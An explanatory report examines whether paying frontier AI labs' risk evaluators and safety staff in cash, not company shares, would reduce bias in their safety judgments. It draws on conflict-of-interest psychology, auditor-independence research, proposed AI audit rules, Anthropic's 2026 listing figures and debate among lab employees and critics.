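# Whether Removing Equity from AI Risk Judges Would Debias Their Judgments

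## Who judges AI risk and how they are paid

In September 2024 a writer on AI safety proposed that the companies building the most advanced AI models should pay the people who assess those models' dangers in cash, not company shares. The writer argued that shares would probably lose value if a company held a model back, so assessors who own them could lose money by warning of a danger. The proposal raises the question of whether assessors without shares would judge the risks more accurately or keep most of their optimism.

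### The people who judge

In this report, a risk judge is anyone whose assessment of danger informs a decision to train, use or release an AI model. Many people with different jobs fit this definition at frontier companies, the few that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Some staff test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or they attack its safeguards to see whether these hold (red-teaming). Testers rarely decide whether a model ships, but they do decide which tests to run, how hard to push, and whether an odd result counts as a warning or as noise. Safety researchers and managers turn the results into a written assessment, choosing its wording and thresholds. Executives approve the release or delay it. Directors can overrule or replace the executives, though by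 then they are usually reading a summary of a summary. Outside reviewers from government institutes or private testing groups also examine some models and can give advice, but they usually have no power to stop a release. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic plans to bring some of them inside the company as embedded evaluators.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose "financially disinterested trustees" can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Something like the 2024 proposal is therefore already in force at one level of the company. However, people with large shareholdings control some of the limits on the trustees' power. The trust appoints four of the seven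 directors, but all seven co-founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that this might happen if founders and employees allied against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold an advanced model back for a couple of months of extra tests. The trustees could then lose to judges who hold shares.

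### Shares, vesting and the size of the stakes

A company that pays in equity grants an employee shares, or options to buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. The shares or options vest, meaning they become the employee's own, in instalments. Vesting commonly takes four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months. An employee who leaves early normally forfeits whatever has not vested. Equity upside is the money a person gains if the shares rise in value. Options are nearly all upside, because they are only worth using if the share price rises above the fixed price.

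Companies tie executives' pay to the share price so that executives want what shareholders want. Darmanin, Mbom and Greenwald (2024) report in *Balancing the Scales* that equity makes up 71% of chief executives' pay in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They also describe rules that keep executives exposed to the share price, such as minimum holding periods and bans on hedging (placing trades that pay out if the company's shares fall).

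Anthropic's overall pay mix is not far from that of a big-company chief executive. The company spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per person per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Share-based pay came to $1.07 billion in the same quarter, according to the company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Equity was therefore about 63% of staff costs. The rest, made up of salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to roughly $475,000 a year for each of about 5,300 employees. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also pay partly in equity, although DeepMind's staff receive shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, whose price depends on search advertising as well as AI.

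Accounts of this kind generally count shares at their value on the day of the grant, not at what they have become worth since. Anthropic's shares gained a public price when the company listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion and, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) summarises reports that employees held a combined $232 billion in equity.

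It is unclear whether that $232 billion includes the seven founders, who hold about $200 billion in nearly equal parts, according to the October count in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). If it excludes them, the average employee holds about $44 million. If it includes them, about $32 billion remains for everyone else, or about $6 million each. Neither average describes a typical employee, because most arrived recently and the early ones probably hold far more than the rest. The workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026).

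The share price also moves quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of 21%, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A holding worth $6 million at the opening price would have lost about $1.2 million, or two and a half years of the average employee's cash pay.

### What removing equity can mean

The mildest version is to stop granting shares and pay cash of equal value. Anthropic could afford this. Replacing share grants for the entire workforce would cost about $4.3 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and risk judges are only part of the workforce. But people would keep the shares they already hold, which are worth $32 billion even on the low estimate, or more than seven years of grants at the present rate. A long-serving judge who switched to cash tomorrow would keep nearly all of their existing stake.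 Now that the company is listed, a judge paid in cash could also buy shares on the open market, unless the company forbade it.

Requiring risk judges to sell their shares on appointment would deal with existing holdings, but they may not be able to sell at that point. Employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, NPR reported, and insiders still had billions of shares locked up under agreements that bar sales for a period after a listing. Nobody can sell unvested shares, so the company would have to cancel those and pay something in their place. A serving judge may also know about faults in an unreleased model, and insider-trading law restricts sales by people with such knowledge. At OpenAI, which has delayed its own listing, staff have no public market for their shares and depend on sales that the company arranges or permits.

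A company could instead swap the shares for a diversified fund, which spreads the money over hundreds of businesses. The judge's savings would still grow with the economy, and a delay to one company's model would barely touch them. A judge who concluded that the whole industry ought to slow down would be in a less comfortable position, because AI developers and their chip suppliers make up a large part of any broad US share index. A fund that left out technology companies would mostly solve this. (A pledge to give the shares to charity is something else again, since the size of the gift still depends on the company's success.)

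Every one of these arrangements leaves a salary, and a salary is a financial stake too, the term here for any money a judge gains or loses depending on the company's fortunes. A rough sum shows how much might remain. The loss a judge can expect from issuing a warning is about

H × d + Y × p

where H is the value of the judge's shares, d is the fraction by which the warning would lower the share price, Y is the future pay that would go with the job, and p is the added chance of losing the job. Removing equity sets H to zero and leaves Y × p. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning would lower the price by 5% and add five percentage points to the chance of losing the job, and that the judge expects three more years at Anthropic's average total pay of $1.28 million, now all in cash. The salary term is then about $190,000. For someone with $44 million in shares the equity term is $2.2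 million, so selling them removes more than nine-tenths of the financial stake. For someone with $6 million it is $300,000, and only about three-fifths goes. A warning grave enough to close the company would put everything in both terms at risk, and the cash-paid judge would stand to lose $3.8 million.

Changing how judges are paid would also not remove their non-financial reasons for wanting a conclusion to be true, such as identity, reputation or loyalty to colleagues. A judge who owned no shares would still work among several thousand people who did.

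### Belief, report and decision

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to worries about it. He said that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business nor political pressure." That promise concerns decisions, but a financial stake can influence what a judge privately thinks (belief) or says (report) before it affects what the judge does or approves (decision).

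Suppose an evaluator tests a new model, and it gives useful guidance on growing a dangerous virus in some runs but makes mistakes that would ruin the attempt in others. Suppose also that a competent reader of these results with nothing at stake would put the chance of the model giving an attacker real help at 10%.

If the evaluator's shares distort her belief, she attributes the successful runs to luck and the mistakes to a lack of ability, and sincerely reports her estimate of 3%. If they distort only her report, she believes 10% but writes 3%, or more likely writes that the tests found "no clear evidence" of danger, which is harder to catch. If they distort only her decision, she believes and reports 10% but approves the release anyway, perhaps because the company's written threshold is vague enough to let her.

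The board cannot tell a sincere estimate of 3% from a shaded one, but the evaluators behind them would probably respond quite differently to a change in pay. An evaluator who shades her report knows what she would have written without the shares, and she can write it once they are gone. If she has instead convinced herself that 3% is right, she has no more accurate estimate to report. Paying her in cash would then help only if beliefs formed while holding a stake fade once the stake is removed, or if she judges the next model afresh.

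### Measuring a lean without the right answer

Bias here means error that leans consistently in one direction, unlike random error. Debiasing a judge means reducing that lean, not just changing the judge's answer. Measuring bias, or a reduction in it, requires a correct answer to compare the judgment with. Weather forecasters get one every day, but people who estimate the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe do not, because the catastrophe has not happened and a run of safe releases is limited evidence of how likely it is.

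Suppose a judge puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% per release when it is really 5%. The chance of getting through ten releases without a catastrophe is about 90% at 1% risk (0.99^10) and about 60% at 5% risk (0.95^10), so ten quiet releases favour the lower estimate by only three to two. It would take about 73 quiet releases to favour it by twenty to one, even if every release carried the same risk, which is hard to believe when each model is more capable than the last. The record is also misleading when a company heeds a good warning and fixes the model, because no catastrophe follows and the judge who gave the warning looks like an alarmist.

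Researchers therefore check whether people with different stakes give different answers after seeing the same evidence. If shareholders averaged 3% and people without shares averaged 8% on the same test results, something connected with the shares would be affecting the answers. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign stakes at random and, with enough participants, attribute a difference of that size to the stakes. But employees choose their jobs and, to some extent, their pay, so those who hold the most shares may have been optimists before they owned any.

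Even a clean comparison of judges with and without shares would show only how much their estimates differ. The group without shares might be too pessimistic, in which case raising the shareholders' estimate to 8% would make it less accurate. Finding no difference would not rule out bias either, because employees paid in cash and employees paid in shares have the same managers and colleagues, and may share any bias that results. Evidence from lending and medicine is useful, despite the distance from AI, because people in those fields can eventually check judgments against outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient recovered.

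## The case for paying risk judges in cash

The writer who made the 2024 proposal worries that decent risk judges will talk themselves into the convenient reading of unclear evidence when they have a lot of money at stake. The writer does not accuse them of dishonesty. The argument below is pieced together from the proposal and the writer's later replies to critics.

1. Frontier companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release.
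2. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so a judge whose warning had that effect would lose money, possibly a great deal.
3. The evidence is ambiguous. Nobody can yet measure or reduce AI risk well, so it will rarely be obvious that human survival depends on a particular decision.
4. Ambiguity gives even honourable people room to rationalise, and a large stake gives them a reason to.
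5. Companies can remove that reason by paying risk judges in cash, and they can afford it because there are few such judges.

One critic objected that anyone whose judgment money could sway when human survival is at stake should not have the job. The writer replied that evaluators will rarely face such a direct choice between the two. The evaluator in the virus example, who holds shares, has to decide whether to rerun a failed test, whether one good answer was a fluke, and whether a mistake would really have ruined the attempt. She can defend either answer each time. If ten such decisions each cut the odds of danger by 12%, an estimate of 10% falls to 3%, though no single decision lowers it by much more than a percentage point.

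The proposal is to pay judges in cash rather than reward them for raising the alarm. One reader suggested paying evaluators nothing until they turned out to be right, then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would shut out capable people with no other income, and that anyone short of money is easier to influence. A prize for correct warnings could also give judges a financial reason to be pessimistic. Cash is worth the same whatever a judge concludes, provided the judge keeps the job.

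### A reply from a new employee

In late 2025 the writer put the argument to a researcher who was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character. The researcher had just said publicly that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. The writer asked why he was comfortable taking equity, since avoiding it seemed one of the most basic precautions for someone who might conclude that further training or release was unsafe.

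He agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing shares would remove much of it. He also distinguished two ways it could do harm. Shares might bias a safety evaluation, or they might give someone who sees the danger clearly a personal interest in going ahead anyway. (In this report's terms, the first distorts belief and the second distorts the decision.) But he planned to accept the shares for now because of what the money could do for charity, his family and his own independence. He said he might give them up later if his role or the situation changed.

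Most of these are reasons for wanting the money, and cash of equal value would meet them, except that it would miss any later rise in the share price. His reply is therefore a better argument against an individual refusing shares at their own expense than against a company policy of paying cash instead. He drew a similar distinction. If safety staff had to give up their equity without compensation, they would earn far less than the people building the models, and some strong researchers would choose the better-paid work.

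Some Anthropic employees think their colleagues and friends distort their judgment far more than their shares do. Another participant in the discussion allowed that this might be true but still recommended turning down the equity, as well as making an explicit plan to resist the influence of the people one spends time with. The reasoning for turning down the equity is sound if the two biases add up, because the larger one then does not make the smaller one harmless. It would fail if they did not add up, for instance if a judge's colleagues had already convinced her so thoroughly that the shares made no further difference.

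### Self-interest that needs no intention

The argument requires money to influence people without their noticing, and psychologists had described how this might happen two decades earlier. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, start from the common distinction between automatic and controlled mental processes. Automatic processes are fast, effortless, involuntary and hidden from introspection. Vision is the standard example, since people with their eyes open can't choose not to see what is in front of them. Controlled processes, such as weighing pros and cons, are slow and tiring, but people can start them deliberately and describe them afterwards.

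Moore and Loewenstein argue that self-interest tends to work automatically, while professional duty usually needs controlled thought. People therefore start with an impression shaped by self-interest and must then correct it, which a busy person may not have the mental capacity to do. Moore and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which Shiv and Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number and then choose between cake and fruit salad. People who had to remember two digits were much more likely to choose the fruit salad than people who had to remember seven. An evaluator finishing a report the night before a launch is probably under a mental load more like that of the seven-digit group, and so less able to correct for self-interest.

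People also demand less proof for a conclusion they want. Moore and Loewenstein, borrowing from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, write that people ask "Can I believe it?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" of an unwelcome one. This is motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In the virus example, the evaluator would ask whether she *can* attribute the successful runs to luck and whether she *must* conclude that the model is dangerous, and could end up at 3% even if she answered both questions honestly.

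It also matters whether judges know the people their decision would hurt. An auditor considering a negative report knows which managers and employees will suffer for it, but doesn't know most of the investors it would protect. A risk judge is in much the same position, because a delay hurts close colleagues and might save people the judge has never met.

All this makes the case for cash more plausible but doesn't prove it. Choosing cake is very different from misreading a biological test, and Moore and Loewenstein say that their account fits many conflicts of interest, but not every conflict or every person. They also say that unfamiliar tasks tend to prompt controlled thought, and judging a new kind of AI model is a very unfamiliar task. If they are right, the automatic pull of money might be weak at first and grow as releases become routine.

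They doubt that punishment would help much, because it is uncertain and far off while the rewards of giving in are immediate. They would start by removing conflicts of interest wherever possible, which they call "the first line of defense", though they do not expect this to be enough. One reason for caution is their own evidence that people in role-playing exercises make self-serving judgments of fairness even when no money is involved.

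### Moral seduction

Financial auditors are probably the closest precedent for risk judges. US law requires public companies to have outside accountants check their financial reports, but the company pays the accountants and can replace them. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing, which they could sell to the companies they audited. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that such arrangements lead to "moral seduction", in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that most professionals do not notice them.

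They describe how an auditor might go wrong over four years. In the first year, he approves an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and he says nothing because objecting would call his earlier approval into question. In the third, he endorses a clear violation rather than admit to two years of mistakes. By the fourth, he and the client are hiding it together. A risk judge could similarly accept a borderline result for one model, then a slightly worse result for the next because it looks much like the one already approved.

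If bias develops this way, cash should work better for a judge who has never held the shares than for one who switches to cash later. A judge who switches after approving four models still has those approvals to defend.

The theory also covers working arrangements. People are readier to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, which is a problem for any reviewer who signs off a colleague's draft. They also shift towards the known views of those they answer to, and executives' views are fairly clear once they have announced a launch date. Moore and colleagues would have auditors make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's, and answer to respected experts whose opinions they cannot easily guess. A company could adopt both ideas for its risk judges without changing anyone's pay.

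The theory also explains why people with a conflict of interest so often deny that it affects them. In 2000 an accountants' representative told the US securities regulator that "we would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Moore and colleagues think most such statements are sincere. They therefore doubted that the regulator would find an email proving deliberate corruption, since people don't write about a bias they haven't noticed. But this makes the theory hard to test, because both a denial and a confession would fit it. Moore and colleagues present several parts of the theory as predictions for others to check, including the claim that lapses come gradually. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether large consulting fees biased auditors.

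Another difficulty with using auditors to argue for cash pay is that rules against owning shares in a client are already standard in financial auditing. Moore and colleagues describe other threats to auditors' independence: the client's power to dismiss them, the prospect of a job with the client, and the sale of other services. For a risk judge, the nearest equivalent is the salary and career that would remain after the shares were gone. Auditing therefore supports the general claim that financial stakes can corrupt honest people's judgment, but it also suggests that a ban on shares may leave plenty of bias.

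### Rules for outside reviewers

People who write rules for outside reviewers of AI companies already treat a financial stake as a threat to sound judgment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information should check frontier companies' safety claims, and that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. They also warn, citing the moral seduction paper, that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries.

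Many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies, so a complete ban might leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues therefore ban direct holdings only for lead auditors, who must also disclose indirect conflicts, and ask everyone else on the audit to disclose any equity they hold. Someone who has recently left a frontier company could still work on a narrow technical part of the audit under someone else's lead.

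They do not think removing shares is enough. An auditor's pay should not depend on the findings, but even a fixed fee leaves the auditor hoping for more work from the same client. They want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment methods that avoid this dependence. One option, set out in Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, is for frontier companies to pay into a common fund for assessments.

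Some evaluators already follow AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent organisations that test AI models. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, helped to write the standard and has published how it applies the rules. It accepts no funding that depends on its results and lets no AI developer control its work. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, and says in its public reports whether it took money. It also discloses other possible conflicts of interest.

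If the psychologists are right, disclosing a stake is a weaker remedy than removing it. Moore and colleagues cite research in which advisers became more willing to give biased advice once the recipient knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Recipients also find it hard to ignore advice even when they know it is meant to manipulate them.

Under Brundage and colleagues' rules, a lead auditor could not own any shares in Anthropic, while the employee who wrote the risk assessment under review could own millions of dollars' worth. Supporters of cash pay can fairly ask why the restriction should apply only to the outsider, who usually has less influence over the release. Part of the reason is that auditors need strangers to trust them, so they have to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. That is a good reason for the rule, but it would hold even if shares had no effect on anyone's judgment.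 The rules therefore show that experts take the danger seriously, but they don't show that banning shares makes estimates more accurate.

### The disputed steps

Companies' practice of paying staff largely in equity is well documented. It is also hard to dispute that the evidence about risk is weak, since even ten releases without incident barely distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one.

The effect of a warning on the share price has to be measured, and it probably varies. Investors might ignore a two-week delay, or even welcome one that prevented an expensive accident, but a warning that ended the development of new models would be ruinous. Shares can bias a judge only through the loss she expects or vaguely fears, so they may matter little in routine assessments but a great deal in the few most important ones.

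The cost of paying risk judges in cash depends on who counts as a judge. Share grants at Anthropic average about $800,000 a year per employee, so replacing them with cash for 200 testers and safety researchers would cost roughly $160 million a year. But the proposal was also meant to cover company leaders, who hold some of the largest stakes and have the most power over a release. Switching their annual pay to cash would leave those stakes in place.

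The sharpest disagreement is over rationalisation. The argument works only if equity changes what judges believe, report or decide, beyond the influence their salaries, careers and colleagues would have anyway. The numbered steps also leave out the assumption that removing the shares would remove the distortion.

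## The case that equity matters little, or is worth keeping

Some people think a risk judge's shares have little effect on her judgment, because her friends, career and past work affect it far more. Others think the shares are useful, because colleagues will take a warning more seriously from someone who loses money by giving it. These positions are in tension, because if a judge barely cares about her shares, her willingness to lose money on them proves little.

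### Friends, colleagues and status

Drake Thomas makes the fullest case that money is a minor cause. He works at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and he holds shares in the company. He spoke only for himself and allowed that others might differ.

Two of his reasons come from his own behaviour. When he argues inside the company for something that would cost it money, he does not notice his shares weighing on him, and he is not sure he has ever thought about them then. He also thinks that if his shares drove his actions, he would work much harder to cut his tax bill. Another reason is that he found it easy to pledge half his shares to charity, and decisions that affect all of Anthropic matter far more to the world, relative to their effect on his wealth, than that pledge did. The pledged shares still give him a charitable reason to want the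 company to succeed, but he would have nearly all of that reason without them, because his colleagues hold far more equity and want to support similar causes.

His last reason is that a person's friends and workplace distort judgment far more than shares do. He guesses that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily affects how someone approaches these questions ten times as much as owning shares does. He considered giving up his shares, mainly so that outsiders could see at least one employee without this particular bias, but he did not expect it to improve his thinking much.

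A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about the money is weak evidence that it has no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders should take this possibility seriously. He said he was biased in many ways, including by his social circle, his stable and prestigious job, his fear of saying something wrong or hurtful, and the appeal of being an insider who knows what is going on. But he felt sure that his shares contributed only "a tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure.

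The reader's objection also applies to that ranking, because Thomas knows about the pull of his friends and the pull of his shares only by looking inward. Most people can feel the awkwardness of disagreeing with a friend. If Moore and Loewenstein are right that self-interest works automatically, people may not feel the pull of money, and it would come last on such a list however strong it was. His point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns what he does. But tax planning takes deliberate effort, and plenty of people who like money neglect it because it is dull.

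In the virus example, a reader with nothing at stake puts the danger at 10%, and the evaluator puts it at 3%. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, these estimates are −2.20 and −3.48, a gap of 1.28. Separate influences on a belief can be added on this scale, so we can roughly divide the gap between her surroundings and her shares. If the ratio is ten to one, her shares cause one-eleventh of the gap, and removing them raises her estimate from 3% to about 3.4%. If the two contribute equally, it rises to about 5.5%. Both ratios are guesses, but a company that got the smaller change would probably never notice it.

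The sum treats equity and social surroundings as separate influences, but they may not be. The colleagues who shape a judge's views at Anthropic mostly own shares too, and if the shares have made them more optimistic, some of the effect Thomas attributes to social surroundings comes indirectly from equity. One reader of the 2024 proposal said they would be far more comfortable if all technical and policy staff went without shares, but worried about the cost. If only a small evaluation team were paid in cash instead of shares, their colleagues would keep their shares and any optimism these cause.

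Thomas finds it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders are secretly chasing profit while deceiving employees about the mission. He thinks it much more likely that they mean well but have mistaken or biased beliefs about what the mission requires, or that they report things selectively under social pressure without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Supporters of cash pay fear something similar, and disagree with him mainly about how much of the bias comes from money.

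Joe Carlsmith, the new Anthropic employee who defended accepting shares, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he also worries the company may be something of an echo chamber, since people readily absorb the views of those around them. He had already published many of his main views on AI before he joined, and he plans to stay in touch with people who see the subject differently. But he would not promise to resist every change that brought his views closer to his colleagues', since they might be right. This is reasonable, but if his estimate of the danger halved after three years, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was new evidence, his colleagues or his shares, perhaps even for him.

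For a few people, selling their shares would make little difference because another tie to the company obviously matters more. *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies* includes a question from Adam Scholl, who made the 2024 proposal, to Holden Karnofsky, a longtime leader of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy who was moving to a think tank to work on AI risk. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Scholl suggested that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development. Karnofsky answered that his wife was not planning to sell all her shares, and that selling them would not do much about his conflict of interest, because nobody would consider him impartial about a company his wife runs. He added that he would pause AI development if the choice were his, and that nearly everything he advocates would lower the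 shares' value if it had any effect.

He is surely right about his own case, but his marriage to the company's president makes it unusual. An ordinary evaluator has weaker ties to her colleagues, so her shares could account for more of her total bias. Thomas also thinks it odd to concentrate on equity when there are easier ways to reduce bias. Whether it is odd depends on how large each cause of bias is and how easily a company can act on it. A new contract can change an evaluator's pay but not her friendships.

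### Years spent on the work

Judges can also become attached to what they have built. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people, proposes rules for decisions that could lead to disaster. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things a human can.) He would never leave such a decision only to people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. But he also distrusts the judgment of anyone who has worked long and hard on a system, even to make it safer. He writes that they struggle to think critically about its dangers because it is hard to "hold both thoughts in your head at the same time."

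Saunders's principle covers safety staff as well as the people who make models more capable. An evaluator who spent two years designing safeguards against the misuse of biology has a motive to believe they work, even if she has never owned a share. A remark in *Wei Dai's Shortform* expresses a similar fear that the members of a movement to solve the problems of advanced AI might come to depend on having good solutions for their identities, livelihoods and social status. Replacing equity with cash would leave all three in place. A company that followed Saunders's principle would bring in judges who had not worked on the model, and they would probably know less about it.

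Saunders offers this as a principle and supports it by reflecting on his own experience and on the Manhattan Project. He does not measure how much the years of work matter compared with the money. He also describes how equity gave OpenAI power over its people whatever they believed. Departing employees received agreements that threatened them with losing vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then used such an agreement to stop that person from telling the public or the government about the dispute.

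OpenAI has since taken steps to undo these arrangements, after they became public and people inside and outside the company objected. They are still a reason to pay employees in cash, even if equity doesn't lead them to deceive themselves. An employee who sees a danger clearly may keep quiet to protect her shares. A company can't so easily threaten to take back salary it has already paid her.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss licensed bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. They write that disclosure and recusal (standing aside from a case) can manage an evaluator's financial conflicts, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. They don't test this claim, and they call for research on when and why evaluators fail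 to be impartial.

The rules at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, show the same difference. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research, has summarised how they apply to a former employee of a company under investigation. If that person still holds shares in the company, this matches one of METR's listed examples of a conflict, and METR has to disclose it. If the person has no shares, no listed example applies, and METR has to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. It is much easier to check whether someone owns shares than whether they still feel loyal to old colleagues.

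But none of this shows that ideology distorts judgment more than money does, because a conflict can be hard to identify and still have little effect. The remedies for financial conflicts are also less dependable inside a company. Recusal works only if someone without a stake can take over, and a company that pays nearly everyone in shares may have no such person. Disclosure may not help either, since Moore and colleagues found evidence that it can make advisers more willing to give biased advice. Supporters of paying in cash could therefore accept that ideology is the harder problem and still want to remove the shares, since a company knows how to do that.

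### Warnings that cost the judge money

The strongest argument for keeping shares is that they make a judge's warnings more credible. One reader of the 2024 proposal, who had already been suggesting something similar, thought the best objection to it was that evaluators should have as much to lose as other employees. A warning that might shut the company down is then a costly signal, which people believe because it is expensive to send. Executives might suspect an evaluator with no shares of being careless with other people's money, but they can hardly suspect this of someone who stands to lose $2 million herself.

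In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A judge who holds shares speaks up only when the evidence is strong, so she warns about 60 of the dangerous models and 45 of the 900 safe ones. A judge paid in cash warns more readily, flagging 90 of the dangerous models and 135 of the safe ones. The company gets warnings about 30 more dangerous models from the judge paid in cash, but also 90 more false alarms.

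| | Judge with shares | Judge paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings given | 105 | 225 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 57% | 40% |
| Dangerous models missed | 40 | 10 |

The shareholder's warnings are more credible because she gives fewer of them, but for the same reason she misses four times as many dangerous models. Which judge does more good depends on how the executives respond to warnings. If they act on every warning, the cash-paid judge stops 90 dangerous models and the shareholder stops 60. If they act only when a judge's warnings are right at least half the time, the shareholder still stops 60 and the cash-paid judge stops none. The reader who set out the objection thought a key question was how much of the problem comes from evaluators who fail to warn and how much from companies that ignore warnings.

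The example assumes that shares make a judge more reluctant to warn but leave her able to rank the models by danger. If the shares instead lead her to misread the evidence, she could miss dangers without her warnings becoming any more reliable. The same reader noted that a warning would also be a weaker signal if the judge were known to be indifferent to wealth, though her indifference might itself make people trust her. Thomas would be such a judge, if he is right about himself.

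The second part of the objection is about loyalty. If evaluators are ordinary employees with ordinary pay, colleagues will see them as part of the group and feel some loyalty to them. The evaluators will also be less likely to see themselves as part of a rival camp of safety people. The rest of the staff may then be more willing to respect the evaluators' decisions when those decisions cost the company a lot.

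Scholl replied that this has things backwards. Ideally, an evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company responds, preferably with actions it settled in advance. If the response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost her, he argued, the company's system for managing risk is broken.

The other reader agreed with all of this but expected companies to have broken systems, so wanted a policy that would work anyway. Fixed responses are hard to write in advance, and someone still has to decide what to do when a result falls between two categories. But this reader also concluded that companies should pay risk judges in cash. The reader thought the case for ordinary equity would be pretty good if every evaluator were an incorruptible altruist, but the evaluators at real AI companies do not meet that standard.

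The audience for the warning matters too. One participant in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* thought that outsiders would get little from the signal, because they can't easily tell what is good for an AI company. Many people already believe that companies talk about extinction because it helps business, so a warning from a shareholder can sound like advertising. With that audience, an evaluator is better off holding no shares. Colleagues, however, know what a delay would do to the share price, and an evaluator who holds shares could tell them that the warning was bad for her shares as well as theirs. An evaluator who needs to persuade both groups has to choose between these advantages.

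The costly signal is also a poor reason to keep any particular amount of equity. If giving up $100,000 would impress a judge's colleagues, she does not need to hold $6 million. Another participant in the 2024 discussion suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and greatly improved the world. Evaluators would then share in success without profiting from a dangerous release. But someone would have to decide whether the AI was safe enough to trigger the payment, and that person would need to be free of the same bias.

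Equity can also carry votes. Karnofsky gave this as one reason for his wife not to sell, since giving up all her shares could change how Anthropic is governed. Votes matter for a founder, but an evaluator's are unlikely to decide anything. A company can also separate votes from wealth, as Anthropic already does by letting trustees with no financial interest elect directors.

### What the money is for

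Carlsmith wanted the money for charity, family, security, freedom to choose his next job and the ability to fund his own projects. He also guessed that people who share his charitable aims should be glad, on balance, that some Anthropic employees, including some leaders and safety staff, accepted equity, though this depends on how much those employees give and to whom.

Some of these benefits could make a judge more independent, because someone with savings can afford to resign or be fired. But unsold shares are poor savings for this purpose, because they may fall in value just when she loses her job over a warning. Cash or a diversified fund would protect her better. Carlsmith plans to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or watch its shares lose value. This leaves his stake unchanged but makes a loss easier to bear, and any judge could do the same without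 a change in company policy. Low spending would probably help more with a decision to speak or resign than with a bias the judge hasn't noticed.

He also owns shares in other companies whose value depends on AI, but he distinguishes these from equity in an employer. A footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains that an employee with influence over safety decisions can directly affect how the company trades safety against the value of its own equity. He also points out that he would have a conflict of interest before any shares vested, because he expected to receive them if he stayed. A judge who plans to refuse the shares later therefore still has a stake until then.

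### Shares pledged to charity

Some Anthropic employees have promised much of their equity to charity, which might seem to remove the problem. Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to US tax-exempt charities and expects to donate most of the rest. Anthropic has encouraged such pledges by matching donations. According to Thomas, the company adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for each dollar that later employees give, on up to a quarter.

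Suppose an early employee holds $6 million in shares and pledges half to charity. She keeps $3 million, and her charities can expect $12 million. Of that, $9 million comes from the company, whose contribution also rises and falls with the share price. If a warning lowers the price by 5%, she loses $150,000 and the charities lose $600,000. Without the pledge, she would have lost $300,000 and the charities nothing. The pledge halves her personal loss but more than doubles the total loss. If she values a dollar for her charities at more than 25 cents for herself, the pledge gives her more reason to want the share price to stay high.

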